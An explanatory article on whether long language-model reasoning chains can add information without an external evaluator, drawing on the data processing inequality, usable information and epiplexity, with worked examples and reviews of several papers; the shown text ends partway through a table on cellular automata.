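# Can long AI reasoning chains add information without an evaluator?

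## What the question means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. These steps form a reasoning chain, which can run to thousands of words. Models that write chains solve problems that the same models fail when they have to answer at once, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. A chain can draw only on the prompt and what the model retains from training. Some researchers conclude that the steps can preserve or lose this material but never add to it, unless something judges them along the way. Others hold that computation itself produces something new. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good deal of it is about the words "information" and "evaluator", which researchers define differently.

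### How a model generates a chain

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. *EMTeC* (2024), an eye-tracking study of people reading machine-written text, gives the usual stopping rule, which is to continue until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

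Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, write the process as a product of probabilities:

$$\pi(y_{1:H} \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_h$ is the token at position $h$, and $H$ is the length of the response. Each factor depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model produces that sequence with probability 0.36.

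Generation of this kind forces the model to commit to a single choice at every step, as Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future*. It also uses one pass through the network for each token, however hard that token is. The basic loop can't delete earlier text, so the model can only correct it by writing more, such as a sentence rejecting the previous line. But later passes can read what earlier passes wrote, so a calculation too long for a single pass can be spread over many.

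### Evaluators, and why they are hard to remove

An evaluator is anything that judges a step or an answer and so influences what the model keeps, changes or drops. An external evaluator relies on something outside the model, such as a proof checker, a program test, a human reader or new data. An internal evaluator is the model's own judgement of quality, which may be written into the chain ("this contradicts the second line") or exist only in the network's internal activity. A closed chain receives no new evidence or outside verdict after the prompt. For example, a model working through a puzzle without tools produces a closed chain, but the chain is no longer closed once the model can run a program and read the error message.

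An experimenter can easily remove an external evaluator by disconnecting the tools, but an internal evaluator is much harder to remove. Even if the experimenter forbids the model to write checks, its next-token probabilities already rank the possible continuations, and that ranking may include an evaluation of where each one leads.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) express this suspicion mathematically in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives one score to a whole sequence instead of a probability to each next token. Starting from the chain rule of probability, they establish a one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive and energy-based models and show that it is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. This equation, from reinforcement learning, calculates the value of a situation by combining the immediate reward with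 a softened maximum over the values of possible next situations. For text, this means that a preference for one next token over another can already include an estimate of how the rest of the sequence will go.

The correspondence holds between mathematical functions, but a real network of limited size may approximate the lookahead badly. The score may also track the wrong thing, since a probable sequence of text can be mathematically false. Even so, "a generator with no evaluator" may not describe any system that an experimenter could build and test. Researchers can add or remove external verdicts, permit or forbid written checks, and look inside the network for signs of judgement. Most claims about what chains achieve "without an evaluator" are about chains without an external evaluator.

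### Four things "adding information" can mean

Suppose a student answers 4 when asked for 2². The student may understand squaring, or may believe that the small 2 means "times two". However long a tutoring model reasons about that answer, it will still fit both explanations. Asking for 3² would separate them, because squaring gives 9 and doubling gives 6. Information here means information about an unobserved fact, such as what the student believes. The standard measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, for a reader with unlimited computing power.

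*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing algebra errors in middle schools, states the point as a corollary. Let $Z$ be the student's true misconception, $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the data about the student that the model already has, and $C_{1:L}$ a chain of $L$ tokens. If a fixed model generates the chain from those data and independent randomness alone, then

$$I(Z; C_{1:L} \mid X_0, Y_0) = 0.$$

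The chain contains no further information about $Z$ for a reader who already has $X_0$ and $Y_0$. This does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, and a new response from the student, or a record of the student's working, can still add information. The equation limits how good the best possible guess can be, but a given model's guess may be much worse than that, and a chain may improve it. For example, a model that answers hastily may ignore how common each error is among students, and a chain may help it take that into account.

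Usable information, by contrast, is the part of the information in some data that a reader with limited computing power can extract and use. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, so the line "8,051 = 83 × 97" adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power. Most people would still find it useful, because they can't see the factors just by looking at the number.

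New random bits are the easiest thing for a chain to add. Suppose a model is asked to name a character in a story and draws from eight names with equal probability. The name it picks carries three bits that were not in the prompt. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which information is generated wherever one message can diverge into several and destroyed wherever several messages converge on one. The bits created by the draw have no bearing on anything that came earlier. Randomness can still help a model search for a solution by leading it to try different candidates, but the draw doesn't indicate which candidates are good.

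Finally, people may mean only that a chain makes the final answer more accurate. There is plenty of evidence that it does. Kellogg (2025), a blogger on AI, quotes a study in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of its time, failed at even two steps of a task when it could not write a chain. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a task can be before models fail it without a chain of thought (CoT). That length has doubled roughly every year, whereas in more general measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the length of task that models complete reliably has doubled every few months. Neither finding requires a gain in mutual information. For example, when a model multiplies two large numbers in a chain, the question already determines the product. The chain adds no information about any unobserved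 fact and needs no random bits, but it changes the answer from wrong to right.

### Execution tasks and search tasks

Long multiplication is an execution task because every step follows from a known rule. To multiply 347 by 26, the reasoner computes 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then adds them to get 9,022. The reasoner never has to choose what to try next, so an evaluator can catch slips but has no choices to guide.

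In a search task, the reasoner must choose among candidate steps without a rule that determines the choice. Harth (2025) gives a small example in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbours that show the same number as each other. The other three each have neighbours that show different numbers. The task is to name a possible sequence.

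A natural first attempt is to make most of the cards equal. This fails because giving four adjacent cards matching neighbours this way takes six zeros, and the seventh card, which sits between two zeros, then has matching neighbours too. The solver then notices that the condition only links cards two apart, which suggests alternating numbers. Alternating almost works, so the solver keeps most of that pattern and changes one card to a third value, giving 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. Now the second to fifth cards have matching neighbours and the rest do not.

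Whether a problem needs search or only execution depends partly on what the reasoner has already learned, so the boundary between the two kinds of task is less firm than the examples suggest. In a footnote, Harth solves the same puzzle by rote. Starting with seven different letters, A-B-C-D-E-F-G, Harth treats each "same neighbours" condition as an equation and changes one letter at a time to make each equation true. Four substitutions give A-B-A-B-A-F-B, which is the earlier solution started from a different card. Anyone who knows this procedure only has to execute it, while someone who doesn't must search for either the sequence or the procedure. A model trained on a vast amount of mathematics may therefore be executing a procedure it has learned when an observer believes it is searching.

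### The main positions

Some researchers hold that a closed reasoning chain can only lose information. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes a setting in which a system receives evidence only at the start, and each round of output depends only on the round before. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the evidence and the current output never rises from one round to the next. It falls whenever a round merges outputs that had been distinct. The argument doesn't apply if the system goes back to the evidence at each step.

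A second position is that self-improvement only extracts knowledge hidden in the model. Huang and colleagues accept that a model cannot create information it does not already contain, but they suggest that it may hold knowledge that is hard to reach by ordinary generation. They suggest it can reach more of this knowledge through "sharpening", in which it acts as its own verifier and shifts probability toward the answers it rates highest. On this view, improvement without feedback requires computation but no new data.

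Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and say that computation creates information if we measure information for an observer with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short to describe, so by classical measures, training added almost no information. They regard this as a fault in the measures. They add that mathematicians, too, derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

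These three positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement, states the theorem's limit on information about the outside world but grants that more computation can improve access to what the inputs already contain. A defender of usable information could accept both points. The sharper disagreement is over whether a model can, in practice, keep improving its access over a very long chain, and whether it can do so without any outside verdict.

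### The generator and the assessor

Harth argues in a post that long chains need more than a generator. The post divides human intellectual work between two components. The thought generator unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into a person's head. The thought assessor is deliberate, and people use it when they mull over an idea and gradually realise that it was worse than it seemed. Harth argues that language models have only the generator, and so resemble a knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind. The lack shows mainly in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, and hardly at all on questions that one can answer in a single step.

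Harth concedes that, in principle, "all sequential reasoning can be bootstrapped with just a thought generator". The generator can read a problem and write step A, then read the problem and A and write step B, and so on. Harth also accepts that models have some ability to assess their own ideas, but says they have no specialised part for it. Harth's remaining claim is that such reasoning is unreliable, because if one step goes wrong, the rest of the argument fails.

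Harth uses a series of attempts at the seven-card puzzle as an illustration. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. A version from that June wrote out a reasoning chain but was still usually wrong. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model later wrote a very long chain with repeated checks, found the key idea several times, and then submitted a wrong solution. DeepSeek's R1 solved the puzzle. One puzzle and a handful of transcripts prove little, but the chat model's failure clearly illustrates Harth's point, because the right idea was in the chain and the model didn't stick with it. R1's success is evidence against that point, because R1 has no separate evaluator and was trained to check its conclusions and try again.

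In early 2025 Harth placed DeepSeek and o3 at about four consecutive steps on a scale of sequential reasoning, but wrote of the scale's numbers, "I just pulled these numbers out of my hat". Harth expected slow progress, with general human-level AI probably more than ten years away, but thought AI could jump from four steps to a thousand within two years if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick.

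The guess soon became outdated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed about half the time on some software engineering ("SWE") tasks with time horizons of years to decades. The forecast covers tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas, so an external evaluator is usually available. Harth had treated reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify and the invention of new concepts as separate cases, and success on checkable software doesn't settle those.

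The claim about the brain is the weakest part. Harth calls its foundation shaky and, when a commenter asked for evidence, said only that language models resemble people who are not paying attention. Other commenters replied that the human cortex is fairly uniform and that a network able to learn language and games could probably learn assessment too. The dispute about chains depends on whether a model judges its own steps well enough, wherever in the network that happens, and not on who is right about anatomy.

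### Whether iteration alone is enough

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, raised a broader form of the question. Iterated amplification is a proposal for making a reasoner stronger by repeatedly letting it think for longer, or letting many copies share the work, and then training it to reach the same results faster. AI companies seem to rely mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Dai asked whether this indicates a defect particular to language models, a defect that human reasoning shares, or a limit that prevents any reasoner from reaching arbitrary levels of ability through iteration alone.

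One reply put some of the blame on present models and called that part fixable. More generally, it said, the limit is evidence. Reasoning can bring the information a reasoner is able to use closer to the total that its data contain, but it cannot make up for observations that nobody has made. Observing something is also often far easier than working it out. The reply gave weather as an example of a hard limit, because small errors in a finite set of measurements grow until the forecast is worthless, however clever the forecaster. It also allowed that much of the progress from verifiable rewards comes from working something out slowly and then training the model to do it quickly, which is close to what amplification was supposed to do.

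The reply is decisive for weather and for the student who answered 4. It is much weaker in mathematics, where the axioms already determine what follows from them and reasoners lack computation and good ideas about where to look. Another participant in the exchange said the limit is knowing where to look. In this participant's view, a reasoner searching a very large space of possibilities has to start with some ability to predict which paths are worth pursuing, and the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming may teach that ability only up to a point.

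## The argument that a chain can only lose information

The claim that reasoning can only lose information rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. The theorem is easy to prove, but people disagree about whether reasoning models meet its conditions and whether the quantity it limits is the one that matters to users.

### Mutual information

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a bit $E$ is 0 or 1. A clerk copies the bit onto a card and gets it right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the card, $O_0$, is fairly sure of the original but not certain. Mutual information measures how far the card reduces that person's uncertainty:

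$$I(E;O_0)=\sum_{e,o} p(e,o)\,\log_2\frac{p(e,o)}{p(e)\,p(o)}$$

Here $p(e,o)$ is the probability that the original is $e$ and the copy is $o$. The product $p(e)\,p(o)$ is what that probability would be if the copy had nothing to do with the original. In this case the product is always 0.25. The two matching pairs actually have probability 0.45 each, and the two mismatched pairs have 0.05 each, so the sum is

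$$0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

A copy that is right nine times in ten therefore carries only about half of the original bit. A perfect copy would carry all of it, and a card filled in at random would carry none. A clerk who always wrote down the wrong value would also convey the full bit, because a reader who knew this could reverse what the clerk wrote.

### The data processing inequality

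Now a second clerk copies the first card, again with 90% reliability, without seeing the original. The second card, $O_1$, matches the original when both clerks are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. It carries 0.32 bits about the original. A third copy carries 0.20 bits, and a tenth carries less than 0.01.

The general rule applies to any sequence $E \to O_0 \to O_1$ in which $O_1$ depends on $E$ only through $O_0$. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. There are two ways to add up the information that both cards together carry about the original:

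$$I(E;O_0,O_1)=I(E;O_0)+I(E;O_1\mid O_0)=I(E;O_1)+I(E;O_0\mid O_1)$$

The vertical bar means "for a reader who already has". Someone who already has the first card learns nothing more about the original from the second, so $I(E;O_1\mid O_0)$ is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(E;O_1)=I(E;O_0)-I(E;O_0\mid O_1)\;\le\; I(E;O_0),$$

because mutual information is never negative. The subtracted term is what the first card could still tell someone who holds only the second. For the two clerks it is 0.21 bits. If the second clerk had reliably swapped every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, it would have been zero. So the theorem rules out a rise in information but doesn't require a fall.

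### From debating models to long chains

Kwan Soo Shin, in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the inequality to debates in which several copies of one language model read each other's answers and revise their own. $E$ is now a set of evidence, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, and $O^t$ is everything the copies wrote in round $t$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The same model parameters operate at every step.
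- The evidence appears once, at the start.
- Each step depends only on the output of the previous step and the parameters.
- The system combines the copies' outputs symmetrically.

Under these conditions, each round carries no more information about the evidence than the one before. The proof needs only the two middle conditions. A debate between different models would obey the same inequality, and Shin accepts that mixing models does not lift the limit.

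Shin slightly overstates the case in claiming that information falls whenever a step merges distinct outputs, as a majority vote does. If one draft describes a treatment as "ineffective" and another says it "had no effect", a step that turns both into the same sentence may lose nothing about the evidence. Information falls only when the merged outputs implied different things about the evidence. Votes usually merge such outputs, so the correction matters more for rewriting and summarising.

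The paper then extends the argument from debates to single models that write long chains, naming OpenAI's o1 and o3. It argues that each step applies the inequality again, so longer chains make the limit tighter: "more internal computation is more compression, not more grounding". Shin presents this extension as a conjecture for others to test, and the experiments are mainly about debate.

### The debate experiments

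The main experiment in *The Reasoning Trap* used 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each claim under 16 procedures. Shin measured accuracy and a "supported faithfulness score", which is meant to show how well the evidence supports the written reasoning. A language model splits each response into small factual statements. Each statement's score is its similarity to the best-matching passage if a second model finds that the passage implies the statement, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average of these statement scores.

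| Procedure | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| One Socratic chain of thought | 0.541 | 0.221 |
| Debate (a protocol called DebateCV) | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without going back to the evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Questioning that consults the evidence again | 0.482 | 0.343 |

The DebateCV debate kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy, but its faithfulness score fell by 43%. With majority voting, the score fell to under 2% of the baseline. When a questioner and a checker went back to the evidence, it recovered to 98% of the baseline. Shin interprets these results as what the theorem predicts, since a closed debate loses its grounding and regains it when the evidence is reintroduced.

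The voting result has a simpler explanation. A bare verdict such as "supported" contains no factual claims to compare with the passages, so it scores about zero however good the reasoning behind it was, even if every vote is correct. Shin proves a version of this and treats the measured 0.006 as confirming it, but the result follows from how the score works. The voters were more accurate than the DebateCV debaters.

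The score also penalises combining evidence from several passages, which reasoning is supposed to do. It checks each claim against one passage at a time, so a conclusion that follows from two passages together, but from neither alone, gets zero and lowers the average. The score favours the recovery procedure, whose checker answers using only retrieved passages and so is likely to write sentences that those passages imply. The procedure was also less accurate than a direct answer, at 0.482 against 0.588.

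The self-questioning procedure never returned to the evidence, so it was as closed as the debate, yet it scored 0.308, which was 0.108 more than the closed debate. Going back to the evidence raised the self-questioning score by only 0.035. Shin concludes that the closed structure is decisive and the debate format is not. However, the format seems to account for more of the loss, although the self-questioning procedure was also much less accurate.

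A replication used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a similar collection based on Wikipedia. The vote again scored close to zero. SocraSynth, another debate protocol, again scored below a direct answer, but by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with more than one on SciFact. The recovery remains untested on FEVER because the model generated its own "evidence" there instead of retrieving it.

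Shin states that the faithfulness score does not estimate mutual information. The score also lacks support from human ratings, because Shin planned a comparison but dropped it when the raters agreed with one another hardly more often than chance. FActScore, an existing measure of factual precision, ranked the groups in the opposite order, at 0.59 for the SocraSynth debate and 0.32 for the direct answer. The experiments give some reason to distrust explanations from a debate, but they don't measure the quantity in the theorem and provide little evidence about a single model working through a long problem.

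### A chain that keeps its prompt

An ordinary reasoning model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because every new token depends on the prompt as well as on the chain so far. If the evidence is in the prompt, the model can consult it at every step. The right description of its state is therefore the prompt $X$ together with the chain up to that point, $C_{1:t}$. For a closed chain,

$$I(E;X,C_{1:t})=I(E;X)+I(E;C_{1:t}\mid X)=I(E;X).$$

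The total information about the evidence stays constant, because the chain adds none that was not in the prompt and the prompt is still there. A companion theorem in *The Reasoning Trap* supports this. It shows that information about the evidence cannot fall in systems that append new output to the old output instead of replacing it. Shin uses the theorem to explain the recovery procedure, but an ordinary transcript also grows by appending.

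Suppose instead that three clerks each read the original bit, with independent errors, and a fourth person takes the majority of their cards. The majority is right 97.2% of the time and carries 0.82 bits, compared with 0.53 for a single card. That is still less than the original one bit, but the later readings recovered some of what the earlier ones had missed. Shin exempts self-consistency, a common method that works this way, in which a model answers the same prompt several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. The errors in a model's repeated readings are unlikely to be fully independent, so its gain would usually be smaller.

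The theorem does apply to a system that discards its prompt and carries forward only its latest output, such as an agent that replaces a long transcript with a summary. If the summary leaves out a measurement and the agent can't look it up again, further reasoning can't recover it. A model may also ignore a relevant line that is still in its prompt, but the theorem doesn't cover that failure because the information is still available.

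### Information about evidence and correct answers

Even where the theorem applies, it limits information about the evidence, which is different from accuracy. A scientific abstract may contain thousands of bits of information, while a choice between two verdicts carries at most one. A system that reads the abstract and correctly replies "refuted" has discarded nearly everything it read, but may still have given its user the answer they needed.

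Accuracy can also rise while mutual information stays the same, as when a chain multiplies correctly. Suppose a clerk copies a bit onto a card and gets it wrong 90% of the time. The card carries 0.53 bits of information about the original, the same as a card that is right 90% of the time. If a second clerk knows about the problem and flips the bit, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% with no gain in information.

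The inequality does limit how accurate the best possible reader could be. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns it into a "reliability ceiling":

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the target output, and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target, or the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the prompt. The ratio is the share of that uncertainty the prompt can resolve. Majumdar shows that no model can exceed this share, whatever its size or design.

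For arithmetic, formal proofs and programs with complete specifications, the ceiling is 1. The prompt determines what counts as a correct answer, so the inequality allows perfect performance. For a medical diagnosis, the ceiling may be lower because a test result is missing, and supplying it would raise the ceiling. Majumdar distinguishes this from creative writing, where part of the uncertainty comes from readers' tastes and no extra context would resolve it.

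If a prompt asks for 347 × 26, the product is fixed. But if a smudge hides the last digit of 26 and all ten digits are equally likely, a model can work out the ten candidate products but has at most a one in ten chance of naming the right one, because no chain can supply the missing 3.3 bits of information about the digit.

A mathematical question such as whether 8,051 is prime also has only one possible answer, so the answer has zero entropy and nothing can have mutual information with it. Theorists can avoid this by treating the problem as randomly drawn, as Majumdar does, but then the prompt determines the answer and the chain still adds no information.

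### Facts that the prompt leaves open

The argument is much stronger for facts that neither the prompt nor the model determines. The clearest case is the corollary in *Probe Before You Preach* about a student's hidden misconception. In the paper's example, a student who answers −4 when asked for (−2)² may have ignored the brackets, multiplied −2 by 2, or made a slip.

Once a reader has the question and the student's answer, the only thing still unknown about the chain is the randomness in sampling. That randomness is unrelated to the student, so the chain can't reduce uncertainty about the student's misconception.

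This sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that, given everything known, the chance of a slip is 20% and the chance of each of the two misconceptions is 40%. The best possible diagnosis is then wrong 60% of the time. No chain can lower that error rate, but a follow-up question can. On (−3)², a student who knows the rule should answer 9, one who ignores the brackets −9, and one who multiplies by the exponent −6. The follow-up has to be chosen carefully, because on (−2)³ the correct rule and the bracket error both give −8.

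Random sampling doesn't help, because the bits it adds are unrelated to the student. Majumdar assumes the same in the general theorem, where the randomness in sampling is independent of the target given the prompt. A reader could learn a good deal about the model's own tendencies from a hundred samples, but still couldn't learn from them which mistake this student made.

The data processing inequality separates new evidence from further processing, which is not the distinction that critics of unjudged reasoning usually want. An evaluator can provide either. An internal evaluator computes its verdict from the same prompt, parameters and randomness as the rest of the chain, so it adds no mutual information about the student. A proof checker adds none in its own domain, because the axioms and the proposed proof already determine its verdict. The student's next answer does add information, even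 if nobody uses it to judge anything. The case for using a checker in long chains of mathematics therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as the errors that models make or the difficulty of finding a proof.

### Certainty that does not lead to the truth

A closed chain can also make a model more certain without bringing it closer to the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. A question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two words with equal probability. The right answer's probability rises to 0.9 if the model writes one word and falls to 0.1 if it writes the other.

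Whichever word comes up, the model is now more certain, and the entropy of its answer falls from 1 bit to 0.47. To measure progress toward the truth, they take the logarithm of the right answer's new probability divided by its old one. The expected progress is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}=\tfrac12\log_2 0.36\approx-0.74\text{ bits}.$$

So certainty always rises while the expected gain is negative. The average probability of the right answer, meanwhile, stays at 0.5.

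The sign is negative partly because a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the logarithm more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 does. The more general fact is that the average probability does not change. Before a model starts a chain, its chance of ending at the right answer is already an average over all the chains it might write. Sampling one of them can raise or lower that chance, but the average over all of them stays the same. The chain can still be useful, because this argument only compares a model that is about to reason with the same model partway through. A model that has to answer at once may have a much lower chance of being right than either.

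Rising certainty can still indicate progress toward the right answer if the model is usually right. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 0.8, and the next step raises that probability to 0.95 in four cases out of five and lowers it to 0.2 in the fifth. The average is still 0.8, but the model becomes more certain only in the four cases where it moves toward the right answer, because it is exactly as uncertain at 0.2 as at 0.8. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term "stepwise informativeness assumption" for the condition that when a step reduces the model's uncertainty, the probability of the right answer should rise on average.

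They looked for signs of it in 16 openly available models. At intervals along each chain, they had the model finish its answer 16 times, then checked whether the right answer became more probable as uncertainty fell. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the correlation was positive for all nine models that had received further training after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Among the seven models with only pretraining, it was negative for four and about zero for one. When the team trained one of the models with a negative correlation on worked solutions, its correlation became positive.

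The result was less consistent on harder competition problems, where the correlation for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was −0.77. The experiment cut every chain off at 600 tokens, which may have been too short for that model. The pattern on the easier problems suggests that a chain's growing confidence is somewhat informative when earlier training has tied reasoning to correct answers. Those answers were an outside judgement that shaped the model before the chain began.

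### The algorithmic version

Mutual information is defined in terms of probability distributions, so it is awkward to apply to a single fixed object such as a proof. Algorithmic information theory instead measures the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π look random, but a short program generates them, so they contain little algorithmic information. For a string of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no such program much shorter than the string itself.

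The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a counterpart of the data processing inequality for this measure, covering computable transformations and certain random ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* uses these "non-growth" results to argue that a fixed computation can't produce information about an outside mechanism from nothing. If a chain is generated without random sampling, anyone who has the model, the prompt and the number of steps can regenerate it, so even a million tokens contain hardly more algorithmic information than those three inputs.

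A worked example supports the same paper's point that more computation can improve access. Suppose a 1 is hidden in one of eight boxes, the other seven contain 0, and every position is equally likely. The full row of boxes determines the position completely, which is 3 bits. Someone who has opened $b$ of the $n$ boxes has gained, on average,

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)\text{ bits}.$$

That gives 0 bits before opening any box, 2 bits after opening four, and all 3 after opening seven, because the first seven reveal what is in the last. Opening the boxes did not change their contents or break any conservation law.

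On this view, the conservation results can't be used to choose between methods, because the same limit applies to a theorem prover, a language model and a program that tries every possibility. The paper applies this to unlimited searches. A short program can describe a search through every possible proof, so by Levin's measure any proof it finds adds very little information to the program. But someone who has only the description must still run the search to get the proof.

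## What computation adds for a reasoner with limited resources

Euclid's axioms imply Pythagoras's theorem, so a reader who could see every consequence of the axioms at once would gain nothing from a proof. Real readers learn something from the proof even after knowing the axioms for years. Around 1970 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described this difference using two kinds of information, both based on the possible states of the world that a statement rules out. Depth information counts all of these states, including those that only a long proof can show to be inconsistent. Surface information counts only those that reasoning of limited complexity can show to be inconsistent. A proof leaves the depth information of the axioms unchanged but raises their surface information.

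In *Information, Processes and Games*, Abramsky (2016) raises the same puzzle about computers. People compute to gain information, but the input already implies the output. A physicist once asked Abramsky how information could increase in a computation when Shannon's theory forbids it, and he had no convincing answer at the time. Part of the answer he offered later is that a useful computation makes one thing explicit and discards the rest. The gain also depends on what the user needs. Turning 3 × 5 into 15 helps someone who needs the product, and the reverse helps someone who needs the prime factors.

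### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the user into a measure. They describe a reader by the set of prediction methods available to that reader, which they call $\mathcal V$. Each method $f$ takes some data $x$ and gives a probability to every possible value of a target $Y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any available method can achieve:

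$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

A method that gave the true value a probability of 1 scores 0 bits of surprise, and one that gave it a probability of 0.5 scores 1 bit. The usable information, or predictive $\mathcal V$-information, is the amount by which the data lower this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

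The symbol $\varnothing$ means the reader sees no data. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the data, so the result is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down both results, and the target is whether the coins match. The two results together determine the target, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A reader who can use only one of the results has zero usable information, because either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%. If the writer then adds the word "match" or "differ", the same reader gains the full bit, even though the writer has not observed anything new or judged anything.

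Xu and colleagues make the point with intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted using RSA, a standard method with a published key. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text. The encrypted and plain versions therefore have the same mutual information with any fact about the message, such as whether it orders an attack. An ordinary language-processing program can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version and much more from the plain one. With $t$ for the decryption procedure,

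$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)>I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\approx 0.$$

Computation can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but not for usable information. Computation can also reduce usable information, as encryption does.

A figure for usable information means little without a specified reader, because almost any line of working would look informative if the reader were weak enough. For a closed chain, the most relevant reader is the model itself, because it must use what it has already written to choose the next token.

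### Random and structured information

Usable information requires a target to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner could get from a body of data before anyone had chosen a target. They consider programs that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. A program costs its own length in bits, $|P|$, plus the bits needed to specify the data with the help of its predictions. The best program makes the total as small as possible:

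$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\big\{|P|+\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

They call the length of this program the epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$. It measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can find. The expected number of further bits needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, which measures what still looks random to that learner. A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a short program can assign each flip a probability of one half, and a longer program does no better. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

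Finzi and colleagues use these measures on three paradoxes. The first is the one that AlphaZero illustrates, that in classical theory a deterministic process cannot increase information. Their simplest answer involves pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. Let the seed have $k$ bits and the output $n$ bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still $k$, because someone with unlimited time could try every seed. For observers limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, they prove that

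$$H_{\text{Poly}}>n-2-n\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any power of $k$. If a generator expands 256 bits into a million, the output contains 256 bits of information for an unlimited observer but looks like nearly a million to a limited one.

The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The epiplexity of the output is close to constant, so the computation produces apparent randomness but almost no learnable structure. A model could raise a long chain's time-bounded entropy by filling it with pseudorandom digits, without getting closer to an answer.

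An experiment with cellular automata shows that computation can also produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 rounds, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using a dataset of 100 million tokens for each rule. They estimated epiplexity from how the model's prediction error fell during training. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the error curve and its final level. A model that keeps improving for a long time has a larger area, which indicates that it has absorbed more structure.

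| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour) | High | Low |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour) | Medium | High |

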